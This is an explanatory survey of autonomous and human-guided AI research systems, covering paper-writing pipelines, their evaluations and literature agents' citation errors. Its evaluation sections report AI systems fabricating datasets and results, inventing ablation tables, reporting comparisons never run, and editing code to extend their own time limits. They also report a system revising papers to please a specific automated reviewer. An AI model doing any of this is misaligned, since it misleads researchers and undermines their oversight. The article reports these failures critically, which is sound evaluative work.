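# Human-guided and autonomous AI systems in scientific research: what each can be trusted to do

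## What counts as autonomous and what counts as guided

Scientists have used artificial intelligence in research since the 1960s, when the DENDRAL project at Stanford began inferring molecular structures from chemical measurements. For most of the time since, each program did one narrow job and scientists did the rest. Some newer systems, which their developers call autonomous, take a topic and return a finished paper with code, experiments and figures. Others work under human guidance, proposing hypotheses, running experiments or analysing data while researchers decide what to pursue and whether to believe the results.

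The line between autonomous and guided systems is blurry because nearly every system involves people at some point. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 21 take human input at one or more points. A person might supply a topic, a code template or an earlier result to improve on, or might approve each step. Of the other three systems, two only review papers.

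### The stages of a research project

Whoever does the work, a research project passes through roughly these stages:

- Literature: finding and reading what others have already established.
- Hypothesis: choosing a question, and a proposed answer that evidence could count against.
- Design: deciding which experiment, data and comparisons would settle the question.
- Execution: writing the code or handling the materials, and running the experiment.
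- Analysis: turning raw output into a finding, with some statement of how sure one can be of it.
- Writing: setting out the finding, the method and the sources in a paper.
- Checking: establishing whether the finding is right, for instance by rerunning the code, repeating the experiment or looking up the citations.
- Review: judging whether the work deserves publication, a job that journals and conferences give to other experts.

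After a failed experiment, researchers often go back and change the design or the hypothesis. When a machine by itself chooses an experiment, runs it and uses the result to choose the next one, the cycle is called a closed loop.

A paper can pass review without anyone having checked it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line.

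### Models, agents, scaffolds and pipelines

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to estimate which fragment of text is likely to follow the text so far. It can answer a question, write computer code or draft a paragraph by producing one fragment after another. On its own it only produces text, so it cannot run the code it writes.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. Software sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model writes a plan and a request, such as to run a script. The software runs the script and adds the output or error message to the model's next input, which the model uses to write its next request. The loop stops when the model reports that it has finished, or when the time or money runs out.

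The scaffold is all the software around the model. It supplies the tools, the memory, the standing instructions and the order of steps. Kirgis and colleagues used a scaffold called OpenClaw, which gave the agent a computer with web access, a research log, a running count of its remaining budget, and the ability to start subordinate agents, one of which reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else. A poor result can come from the model or the scaffold, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with a different model in a different scaffold, and nearly all the same failures recurred.

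Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes workflows, which follow a route fixed in advance by code, from agents, which choose each step based on the results so far. Research systems often combine the two. The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with university researchers to produce whole machine-learning papers, is a pipeline, a fixed sequence of research stages that each pass their output to the next. It always goes through ideas, experiments, writing and review in that order. But in the later version's experiment phase, language models choose which of many attempts to extend, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026).

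### Three questions inside one word

Several groups have each graded research systems on a single scale of autonomy, and their grades conflict. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts The AI Scientist at level 2 ("Human-Verified, AI-Executed") on a scale from 0 to 4, while Ding and colleagues put it at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. Both grades are defensible because the scales use different criteria. The first depends partly on who has the authority to validate results, and people still have it. Ding and colleagues give level 4 to any system that feeds its results back into its next step, as The AI Scientist does. A single scale is also hard to apply consistently. When a second coder graded ten of Ding and colleagues' systems from their abstracts, the two coders agreed on the autonomy level of only five.

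The disagreement mostly goes away if one asks separately who chooses the question, who carries out the steps, and who checks the result.

Choosing a research question involves picking a field or broad problem, then a particular hypothesis to test within it. Machines now often pick the hypothesis. Ross King, whose group built the early robot scientist Adam, observes that present systems usually work in domains that people chose and rarely decide for themselves which problems are important (King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*).

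Automation has gone furthest in carrying out the steps of research, though unevenly. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as first author, required human co-authors to declare the human and AI shares of the work at four stages. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025) reports that people contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design, and left more of the data analysis and writing to the AI. AI autonomy also varied by task in the project described in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on building a language model. The project's core contributors rated autonomy for each task, and their ratings ranged from level 2 to level 4 out of 5. They concluded that one level for the whole workflow would describe it badly.

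The word "autonomous" misleads most on the checking axis, because a system can check its own work without comparing it to anything outside itself. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that ran a closed loop. In seven, an internal score or a benchmark number triggered the next step, and for an eighth, the released material did not support the developers' claim of a loop. Only CAMEO, a materials-science system older than language-model agents, used a physical measurement to decide what to do next. Cost partly explains this. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where verifying a candidate answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

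The table places four common kinds of system on the three axes. The entries describe typical use, and individual systems depart from them.

| Kind of system | Who chooses the question | Who carries out the steps | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper-writing pipeline (The AI Scientist) | A person names the field; the system generates specific ideas | The system, from code to manuscript | A language model acting as referee; people afterwards, if at all |
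| Hypothesis-proposing assistant (Co-Scientist, for biomedicine) | A scientist sets the goal; the system proposes and ranks hypotheses | The system does the reading and ranking; scientists run the experiments | Agents criticise the proposals; scientists test them |
| Self-driving laboratory (Eve, for drug screening) | People fix the objective and the permitted experiments; the system picks each one | Robots and control software | Instruments measure and software interprets; people judge what the finding is worth |
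| Chatbot used by a scientist | The scientist | The scientist, handing over single tasks | The scientist |

*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a case in which the work was divided differently. AI did a much larger share of the discovery than before, and mathematicians then checked, digested and presented the result.

None of the axes measures how good a system is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and treats it as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's capability. King makes the same distinction for science, noting that a system working in a narrow space defined by people may make an important discovery, while one with complete freedom may produce trivial or incorrect work. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use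 AI research agents*, argues that researchers who delegate work to these tools must still oversee them, disclose what the tools contributed and answer for the result.

### Human work inside an autonomous run

Under a strict definition, no person contributes to a fully autonomous run between setting the topic and receiving the finished output. In a human-guided run, people choose among hypotheses, change designs or correct results while the work is under way. This distinction leaves out a lot of human work, either because it happens before the run starts or because it seems too routine to count.

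Code templates are an example of work that people do beforehand. The first version of The AI Scientist started from a program that already trained a small model, measured its performance and drew the plots. For one topic, people had also tuned the program's settings and added another measure of quality. The system then looked for variations. Much of the experimental design was therefore in place before the system produced an idea. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), which introduced a version without templates, acknowledges that depending on them significantly constrained the original's autonomy.

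Choosing the problem is a contribution even when an AI does everything after that on its own. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits an agent called Aletheia with producing the mathematical content of a paper without human intervention. The research team had given it the problem of calculating quantities called eigenweights for all the classical groups. A large part of a mathematician's skill is knowing that a problem is open, worth solving and perhaps within reach.

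Researchers may also help a system during the run. In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents got past every technical obstacle except a bug in the scaffold, which the researchers patched by hand. By the deadline, the agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewing step rated "Weak Reject", with notes on what they would do with more time. The researchers extended the deadline by 24 hours and also asked for a rewrite because the prose was so hard to follow. The original authors still rejected both of the agents' papers. Such help can only make a system look better, so a failure despite it is fairly strong evidence of the system's limits, while a success that depended on it would count for less.

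Selection is the easiest human contribution to miss. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a conference workshop in 2025. For one of them, people had picked 1 idea out of 25, then 1 experimental attempt out of 8, then 1 write-up out of 24. Another paper began with 136 ideas. Yamada and colleagues reply that nobody edited the papers, and that without any filtering the system would have produced the same three among many others, at greater total cost. This seems right as a point about authorship, but a user can't tell from it what to expect from a single run. Suppose one write-up in twenty is good, and that quality varies independently from one to the next. Someone who generates 24 and can recognise a good one has about a 71% chance (1 − 0.95²⁴) of finding at least one, while someone who generates only one has a 5% chance. Because people chose which ideas and experiments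 went forward, these runs count as human-guided under the strict definition, though the guidance was light.

People gave similar help with other papers that companies presented as the work of an AI. Carl is a system from the Autoscience Institute. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers accepted three of Carl's four papers, which had "varying levels of human input". According to AI News' *Autoscience Carl*, people gave Carl "continue" or "stop" signals at certain stages and did the citations and formatting by hand. AI News adds that the signals did not influence the specifics of the research, which is hard to accept entirely, since stopping a weak project is a research decision. Scientific American reports that people verified the results from Zochi, Intology's system, before submission and dealt with the reviewers.

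Readers often cannot tell how much selection took place. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues coded, eight came with no account of how the developers selected results.

### What success can mean

Tests of these systems use several measures of success, and the same piece of work can do well on one and badly on another.

Completion is the weakest standard. It requires only a finished product, such as a paper with all its sections and figures. Yamada and colleagues ran the template version of The AI Scientist with different language models on the same topic, with 51 ideas each. Llama-3.1 405B completed 27 papers and GPT-4o completed 12. But the Llama papers got lower scores from an automated reviewer, a language model that scores papers as a conference referee would. They averaged 1.11, compared with 2.67 for the GPT-4o papers, on a scale where 1 means a very strong reject.

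Correctness means that the claims follow from what the system did and hold up when someone repeats the work. Undark describes a test in which Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues added noise to a dataset to make near-perfect accuracy impossible. The AI Scientist-v2 still reported 95% accuracy, and sometimes 100%. It had apparently sometimes made up a dataset while stating in the report that it had used the original. Reporting a number, result or source that no experiment or document produced is called fabrication, and the finished paper may show no trace of it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that access to a system's logs made it significantly easier to detect faults such as selective reporting.

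A finding is novel if nobody has established it before. A reviewer can rate an idea as novel without knowing whether it is true, so *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) had its reviewers score novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness separately. Conversely, human reviewers at Agents4Science saw papers that were technically correct but lacked creativity. Requiring both correctness and novelty rules out many results. The system in *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) returned 19 discoveries from hundreds of automated experiments. After outside review, code inspection and attempts at replication, 6 were judged at least minimally sound and incrementally novel.

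A finding is significant if it is worth having. A verifier, meaning a procedure such as a proof checker that mechanically decides whether an answer is right, can't determine this. In the shadow evaluations, one of the two papers scored 3 out of 4 for originality but 2 out of 4 for both quality and significance, and received an overall grade of clear rejection.

Acceptance by reviewers gets the most publicity of any measure, but it mixes the others together and adds a good deal of chance. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. Acceptance rates also depend on the venue. The workshop that The AI Scientist entered accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference that year.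 And because generating a paper is cheap, a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest.

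## Producing a whole paper without a person

The AI Scientist is unusually well documented for a system that produces whole papers. Its developers have released the code for both versions, along with the prompts and some of the papers.

### From a code template to a manuscript

To start a run of the first version, from 2024, people supply the template program and one or two example ideas. The system then prompts the language model to act as an ambitious PhD student and propose an idea that it could test by changing the program. The model writes a title and an experimental plan, and rates the idea out of ten for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The system adds each idea to an archive and includes the archive in the next prompt, so later ideas tend to extend or vary earlier ones.

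The model then checks whether the idea is new. It writes a query for Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and reads the abstracts of the top ten results. It can do this for up to ten rounds. The idea counts as novel if the search finds no close match, but poor queries can miss a match that exists.

For each idea that survives, the model plans up to five experiments. A coding assistant called Aider edits the program, and the system runs it for up to two hours per experiment. If the program crashes, Aider gets the error message and can try up to four times to fix the code. The results go into a journal, which the model consults before the next experiment. Afterwards Aider rewrites the plotting script and notes what each figure shows.

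Aider writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section from the notes and figures. The system runs up to 20 more rounds of literature search to find citations, and the model must give a reason for each one. Finally, the system corrects formatting errors until the document compiles, and the automated reviewer scores it.

Yamada and colleagues examine one paper from this version in detail. It proposed a change to diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The change split the noise-removing network into one branch for overall shape and one for local detail. The main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly, and on one dataset the error fell by 12.8%. On another dataset the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper described as a "3.3% improvement". The paper also named the wrong graphics processors, a detail the model had no access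 to. Because of a coding mistake, the step that was supposed to enlarge the local branch's input did effectively nothing. The developers, who know the field, suspected that the method worked for a different reason from the one given in the paper. They also say the automated reviewer caught only some of these problems.

### Completion and cost

The developers ran this version with four language models on three topics: diffusion, small language models, and "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. Each model worked through 154 ideas in total. The table adds up the three runs. The automated reviewer gave the scores, and a 5 is a borderline accept.

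| Model | Papers completed | Mean score, by topic | Total cost | Cost per completed paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 (53%) | 2.9 to 3.4 | about $750 | about $9 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 79 (51%) | 2.6 to 2.8 | about $30 | about $0.40 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 66 (43%) | 1.1 to 1.3 | about $360 | about $5 |
| GPT-4o | 43 (28%) | 2.6 to 2.8 | about $900 | about $21 |

Yamada and colleagues put the cost at roughly $10 to $15 a paper, but dividing their totals by the number of completed papers gives a much wider range. These totals probably leave out the hardware. Each run used eight high-end graphics processors for about 12 hours, and the $10 total for a DeepSeek Coder run could hardly have covered renting them.

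GPT-4o completed the fewest papers largely because it struggled with LaTeX, the typesetting language of the conference template. DeepSeek Coder often produced edits in a format that Aider could not read.

### A tree of experiments

The template version follows a single line of experiments. If its approach turns out to be flawed, it can adjust the next experiment, but unlike the later version, it keeps no alternatives to return to. The later version first consults the literature while drafting a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract. It then writes the first program from scratch, usually with public datasets.

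Yamada and colleagues describe the experiments as a tree in which each node is one attempt. A node holds a plan, the program that carries it out, and the results, including error messages, measurements and figures. The system marks a node as buggy if the program crashes or if a model that can read images finds a problem in the figures, such as a missing legend.

At each step the system picks several nodes and extends them in parallel. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node and tries to repair it. Otherwise it picks a working node that looks promising and tries to improve it. GPT-4o chooses the working node by comparing measured performance, how training went and the quality of the plots. Each repair or improvement becomes a new node attached to the old one.

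The search has four stages:

1. Get a basic version of the experiment to run.
2. Tune its settings.
3. Carry out the main research plan.
4. Run ablations, which remove or vary one part of the method to measure what that part contributes.

At the end of each stage, a language model selects the best node, and the next stage starts from it. For the papers sent to the ICLR workshop, the budget was 21 nodes in the first stage and 12 in each of the others, with up to an hour per node. A whole paper takes between several hours and about 15 hours.

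Any search that keeps the best-looking result will sometimes keep a fluke. The system guards against this by repeating experiments with different random starting points and reporting the mean and spread. Repetition does not help if the program has a flaw that improves the score every time. In the language-modelling runs, for example, programs sometimes leaked to the model the text it was supposed to predict, which made its predictions look impressively good.

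### The automated reviewer

The automated reviewer runs on the model o4-mini, which receives the text of the paper and the guidelines that NeurIPS gives its referees. It returns marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a decision to accept or reject. The system collects five reviews, and the same model, acting as the senior referee who settles disagreements, combines them into one.

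Yamada and colleagues tested whether the automated reviewer's decisions agreed with human ones by running it on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its rejections as well as its acceptances. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. A reviewer that rejected every paper would score 50%. The automated reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, and 66% on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. The human benchmark, from one of the two-committee experiments at NeurIPS, was 66%.

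Sakana AI says on this basis that the reviewer "matches human performance". The averages match, but the errors are very different. The automated reviewer accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected and turned down 17% of those the conference had accepted. The corresponding figures for the human committees were 17% and 52%.

That matters a lot when most of the papers are weak. Suppose 10 out of 100 machine-written papers deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about 8 of the 10, plus about 47 of the other 90, so only about one in seven of its accepted papers would deserve acceptance. A human committee would accept about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, so about one in four would deserve it.

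The reviewer's strictness also depends on how the prompt is worded. In one of the developers' tests, telling the reviewer to reject papers when uncertain cut wrongful acceptances from 45% to 18% but raised wrongful rejections from 15% to 41%. The accepted ICLR papers were also final versions, which authors had revised after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions, so some of the agreement may come from recognising polish.

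Using this reviewer, Yamada and colleagues found that newer language models produced better papers. Across models released between 2023 and 2025, release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.52). Papers from the newest models came close to the borderline for a workshop. Scores also rose as the number of nodes in the search increased from 4 to 32. The samples were small, with three or six papers for each model and six for each number of nodes. The reviewer scored each paper in the node comparison five times.

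### An independent test of the 2024 version

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the template version themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, so their findings do not apply directly to the tree-search version. A third-year computer science student with strong Python skills set up the system and ran the experiments. The topic was reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. The template trained a simple algorithm on a standard set of film ratings, and the language model was GPT-4o. The team gave the system two example ideas, and it generated ten more.

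The novelty check labelled all 12 ideas as novel. One was micro-batching, a well-known training technique. Another, e-fold cross-validation, was one of the team's own examples, and other papers had already described it under that name. Those papers were on Semantic Scholar, but the manuscript on the topic did not cite them.

Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors that the system could not fix. In the programs that did run, the first round of edits added only about 8% to the length of the code on average, and later rounds added much less. Code that ran did not always produce a valid experiment. The e-fold experiment should have tried several values of a setting, but the program kept it at 2. The system also never reran the standard method for comparison, so the new method wrongly appeared more accurate.

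The other seven experiments each produced a manuscript. Four of the seven contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". The median paper cited five sources, and only 5 of the 34 citations across all seven dated from 2020 or later. One paper claimed its algorithm was energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds. It did not discuss whether a one-second difference was meaningful or why memory use had increased.

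The system's own reviewer rejected all seven papers. Some of its criticisms were fair, such as the reliance on one small dataset, but it did not notice the flawed results or the missing sections. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten papers written by people, half of which human referees had accepted. It recommended only one, which the referees had rejected. The developers later found the reviewer lenient. The choice of model may explain the difference, since a reviewer running on GPT-4o rejected 88% of accepted papers in their comparison.

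A score from such a reviewer can still help compare versions of a system or choose which papers a person should read first. It cannot show that the reported numbers came from an experiment, because the reviewer has no access to the code or logs. Better prose could also explain some of the rise in scores with newer models.

The whole test cost $42 in language-model fees, or $6 a manuscript. People spent 15 hours writing the template and about 10 more preparing example ideas, checking outputs and refining results, or roughly 3.5 hours a manuscript. Installation took another 5 hours. Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for a comparable paper, and they compare the manuscripts' quality to that of a rushed student assignment. The test used only one topic, one dataset and one template, so its exact percentages are not reliable estimates of general failure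 rates.

### The failures its developers report

The developers' own list covers both versions and looks much the same. In the *Nature* article of March 2026, Yamada and colleagues name these common failures:

- naive or underdeveloped ideas
- incorrect implementations of the main idea
- a lack of methodological rigour
- errors in carrying out experiments
- figures duplicated between the main text and the appendix
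- hallucinations, such as inaccurate citations

Their supplement describes more specific problems. Separate runs often produce very similar ideas. Comparisons may be unfair because one method has a larger network or more computing time than the other. Early versions of the system invented whole tables of ablation results when the data were missing, and explicit instructions reduced this but did not stop the system from inventing some details. When experiments ran over the time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit. In another run, its program saved nearly a terabyte of copies of its work.

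Yamada and colleagues advise against taking the papers at face value and suggest that researchers treat them as hints to follow up, a much more modest use than "end-to-end automation" implies.

### General-purpose agents: ResearchArena

By 2026, an agent could produce a paper without such an elaborate scaffold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave three general-purpose coding agents a topic, a computer and short guidelines on what to deliver at each stage. The agents were Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, producing 117 papers in all. The setup, ResearchArena, cost about $9 a paper.

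Three kinds of reviewer assessed every paper. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system, read only the manuscript. The three agents then reviewed all the papers, including their own, with access to the code and logs. Finally, two members of the research team inspected each paper and its files, focusing on whether the work was honest and properly done.

| Measure | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
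|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| Paper did not match the code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| False or faulty references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Experiments departed from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

Judging the manuscript alone, the Stanford reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, between its averages for rejected ICLR papers (5.34) and accepted ones (5.59). This is weak evidence that Claude Code is competitive with people, because the reviewer barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. Its averages for the two groups were only 0.25 apart, whereas human referees' were 1.52 apart.

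Access to the files lowered every agent's score. Some mismatches in the table are settings that differed between the paper and the code, and some faulty references are real papers with wrong details, so not all of these errors are strictly fabrication. Others were invented, including comparisons that Kimi Code reported but never ran. Codex had few such problems, but it often presented its work as a small pilot study with limited evidence. Its scores did not improve when the team repeated its experiments on eight faster processors.

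Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. The differences between agents in the same setup suggest that honesty depends heavily on the choice of agent, even when the manuscripts look similarly finished.

### Improving on published papers: ScientistTwo

The strongest results so far come from a system with a narrower task and a much larger budget. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that starts with a published machine-learning paper and tries to beat its method. People have therefore already supplied the problem, working code and a result to improve on, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations started from a research question.

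ScientistTwo first lists the weaknesses of a published method and generates ideas for fixing them. It reproduces the original result on a small part of the data and tests each idea there. A critic agent then discards the idea, sends it back for more engineering or approves it for a full test. Later ideas draw on the records of earlier successes and failures. Once it has a winning idea, the system runs ablations, drafts a paper and submits it to an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer. If the score is below 8 out of 10, another agent plans and runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms, up to a fixed number of rounds.

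The system improved on the published method in 86 of 107 cases. The average gain was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains account for much of the average. Trying many ideas and keeping whichever does best on the benchmark probably inflates the gains somewhat. A paper took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average.

ScholarPeer gave these papers higher average scores than the accepted human-written papers from the same conferences. This is weak evidence, because the system had revised its papers to score well on ScholarPeer. The Stanford reviewer provides a fairer comparison because it played no part in the revisions. It gave the ScientistTwo papers an average of 5.6 on problems from NeurIPS 2025, against 5.5 for the human-written papers, and 5.4 against 5.2 on a handful from ICLR 2026. On problems from ICML spotlight papers, the human-written papers scored higher,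 at 6.1 against 5.7. The leads of 0.1 and 0.2 are too small to mean much, since the same reviewer's scores for accepted and rejected papers in ResearchArena were only 0.25 apart. The averages also leave out the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo failed.

A test on 49 of the problems shows the effect of revising for one particular reviewer. The first round of review and extra experiments raised the average ScholarPeer score from 5.2 to 6.9, and the share of papers that the Stanford reviewer would accept from 49% to 73.5%. A second round raised the ScholarPeer average to 7.6, but the Stanford acceptance rate fell to 69.4%. The first round seems to have improved the papers by both reviewers' standards, and the second mostly by ScholarPeer's.

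Nam and colleagues also asked nine experienced human reviewers to compare 33 of the papers with accepted human-written ones. The reviewers rated the two groups equal overall. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks but found the human papers' methods slightly sounder. This comparison is better evidence than the automated scores, though the developers organised it.

ScientistTwo also has agents that check its papers against the code and look up the references. Without these agents, 11 of 50 audited papers described a method that did not match the code, and 19 of 1,840 references were hallucinated. With them, the audit found neither problem in 49 papers, and every reported score was reproducible. The agents were built to fix the kinds of fault the audit checks for, so the clean result is weaker evidence about other kinds of error.

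## Reviewing the literature

A system that reviews the literature badly may present an old result as new. The AI Scientist did this when its search missed papers that already described one of its ideas by name. Literature agents specialise in this kind of review. Given a question, they search for papers, pick out the relevant passages and write an answer with citations. The answer may be as short as a sentence or as long as a survey of a whole field. Several companies sell general-purpose versions, known as deep-research tools, that search the open web as well as research papers.

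### From a question to a cited answer

A language model on its own can draw only on its training. A literature agent first finds passages in real papers and adds them to the model's input, a method that researchers call retrieval-augmented generation. OpenScholar, from the University of Washington and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), follows the usual steps. As Asai, He and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenScholar*, it works like this:

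1. Query generation. A language model turns the question into keywords, because the search service of the Semantic Scholar database handles long questions poorly.
2. Retrieval. The system has its own store of 45 million open-access papers, cut into blocks of 250 words. A small model has turned each block into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system does the same with the question and takes the 100 blocks with the most similar numbers. It adds papers from Semantic Scholar and from a web search.
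3. Re-ranking. Another model reads the question together with each passage and scores the passage's relevance. For questions that need several papers, the system keeps the best ten passages, with at most three from any one paper. Frequently cited papers get some extra weight.
4. Drafting. The language model writes an answer and marks which passage supports each claim. It then writes up to three criticisms of its own draft, searches again if something is missing, and revises.
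5. Citation checking. The model looks for claims that need a source but lack one, and adds citations from the retrieved passages.

Asai and colleagues removed steps from their system one at a time to see which mattered. They scored citations from 0 to 100, based on whether claims had support and whether each citation was relevant. On computer science questions, the version with a small language model scored 47.9, compared with 28.2 without re-ranking and 44.0 without the final check. Re-ranking, which chooses the passages to use, therefore improved the citations more than checking them afterwards did. The same was true of a version that used GPT-4o.

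PaperQA2, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, has similar steps but can repeat or reorder them. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how it can search again with new keywords if it finds too few papers, and how it can find the papers that a relevant paper cites and those that cite it. A version with a fixed order of steps answered significantly fewer questions correctly. FutureHouse later used literature agents in Robin, its system for proposing drug treatments.

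### Three kinds of citation error

A literature agent can cite a paper that does not exist, cite a real paper that does not support the claim, or miss a paper that matters.

Invented references are the easiest to catch. When Asai and colleagues asked GPT-4o for references without giving it a search tool, 79% of those in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist. OpenScholar with the small model invented none in the same test. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) explains why readers may not notice invented references. It found real surnames from a field recombined into new author lists, and well-known journals paired with titles they never published. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyzes 100 fabricated citations in NeurIPS papers, argues that this is worse than a typing error because a reader can still find a paper whose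 author's name is misspelled.

Invented references do reach print, though they are still uncommon. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) searched the computing education literature and found 30 of them in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. Most of the suspicious-looking references turned out to contain ordinary mistakes.

AI systems invent fewer references when they search the web, but they still invent some. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the links that ten commercial systems gave as sources. They counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of it. By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The two deep-research agents together invented 10.7% of theirs, compared with 4.8% for models that ran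 a simpler search, though Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's 3.5%.

A mechanical check removes most dead links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 5–16% to under 1%. The research pipeline AutoResearchClaw also includes a citation check.

Confirming that a cited paper exists does not show that it supports the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) audited 4,649 citations to real papers that three models gave when answering open biomedical questions. Of the cited papers, 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% were the wrong paper. A language model made these classifications, and a second model classified 11% as the wrong paper, so the exact share is uncertain.

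*DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that a survey-writing system can cite real papers without citing relevant ones. Of the system's references, 99.6% matched a real paper, but a language model judged only 57% of its citations relevant to the claims they accompanied. When the developers removed the stage that plans the text and checks citations as it writes, the share of real references dropped to 61% and the share of relevant citations to 51%, so that stage did more to prevent invented references than to make citations relevant.

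Agents also exaggerate how closely a paper matches a question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked six recent systems whether a set of earlier papers had already studied particular questions. Independent checks rejected 26 of the systems' 38 claims that a paper was a near match. The systems' own checks caught 21 of those 26 wrong claims but rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones. Removing the claims that failed the systems' own checks would raise the share of correct claims from about a third to nearly two-thirds. An agent with this fault could talk a researcher out of a good question, which is the opposite of The AI Scientist's mistake.

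Missing papers are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of what an agent should have found. Researchers often use the reference list of a human-written paper instead. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) found that a pipeline which repeatedly followed references recovered about ten times as much of these lists as a keyword search did. It also found the lists to be a poor standard, because a language model rated only 51% of the human citations as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% for the best automated rankings. People cite papers for reasons other than topic, so an agent whose results differ from a human list may not have made a mistake.

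There is some direct evidence that agents miss important work. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that Google's and OpenAI's tools did poorly at identifying the more valuable papers in language research and relied heavily on existing surveys instead of the original studies. The test covered only a few reports.

### Short answers and encyclopaedia articles

The first claim that an agent could beat experts at reviewing the literature came in 2024. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each answer was in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were studying for a doctorate each tried a subset of the questions. They had about a week and full internet access, and were paid for correct answers.

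PaperQA2 was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 73.8% for the people. Across all questions, the two were about level, at 66.0% and 67.7%. PaperQA2 did better on the first measure partly because it declined to answer more often, attempting about 78% of the questions while the people attempted about 92%. Declining at the right times is useful in a research tool, but "superhuman" overstates the result.

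Models have improved since then, though they still need to search. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) removed the answer options from LitQA2 and gave the questions to GPT-5.4. The model answered 17.6% correctly from its training alone, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with an index of life-science papers. A successor test, LitQA3, is part of *LABBench2* (2026).

FutureHouse also used a version of PaperQA2, called WikiCrow, to write 240 encyclopaedia articles about human genes that already had substantial Wikipedia pages, for about $4.50 each. Experts then graded 375 statements from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles without knowing which source each came from.

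| Statement | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Had a citation that supported it | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Had a citation that did not support it | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Had no citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

Skarlinski and colleagues examined the unsupported statements and found 12 reasoning errors in WikiCrow's and 26 in Wikipedia's. Grading each statement against its source is a strong method. But Wikipedia's gene pages are a weaker baseline than a review by specialists, and the grades don't measure whether an article left out something important.

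### OpenScholar against expert answers

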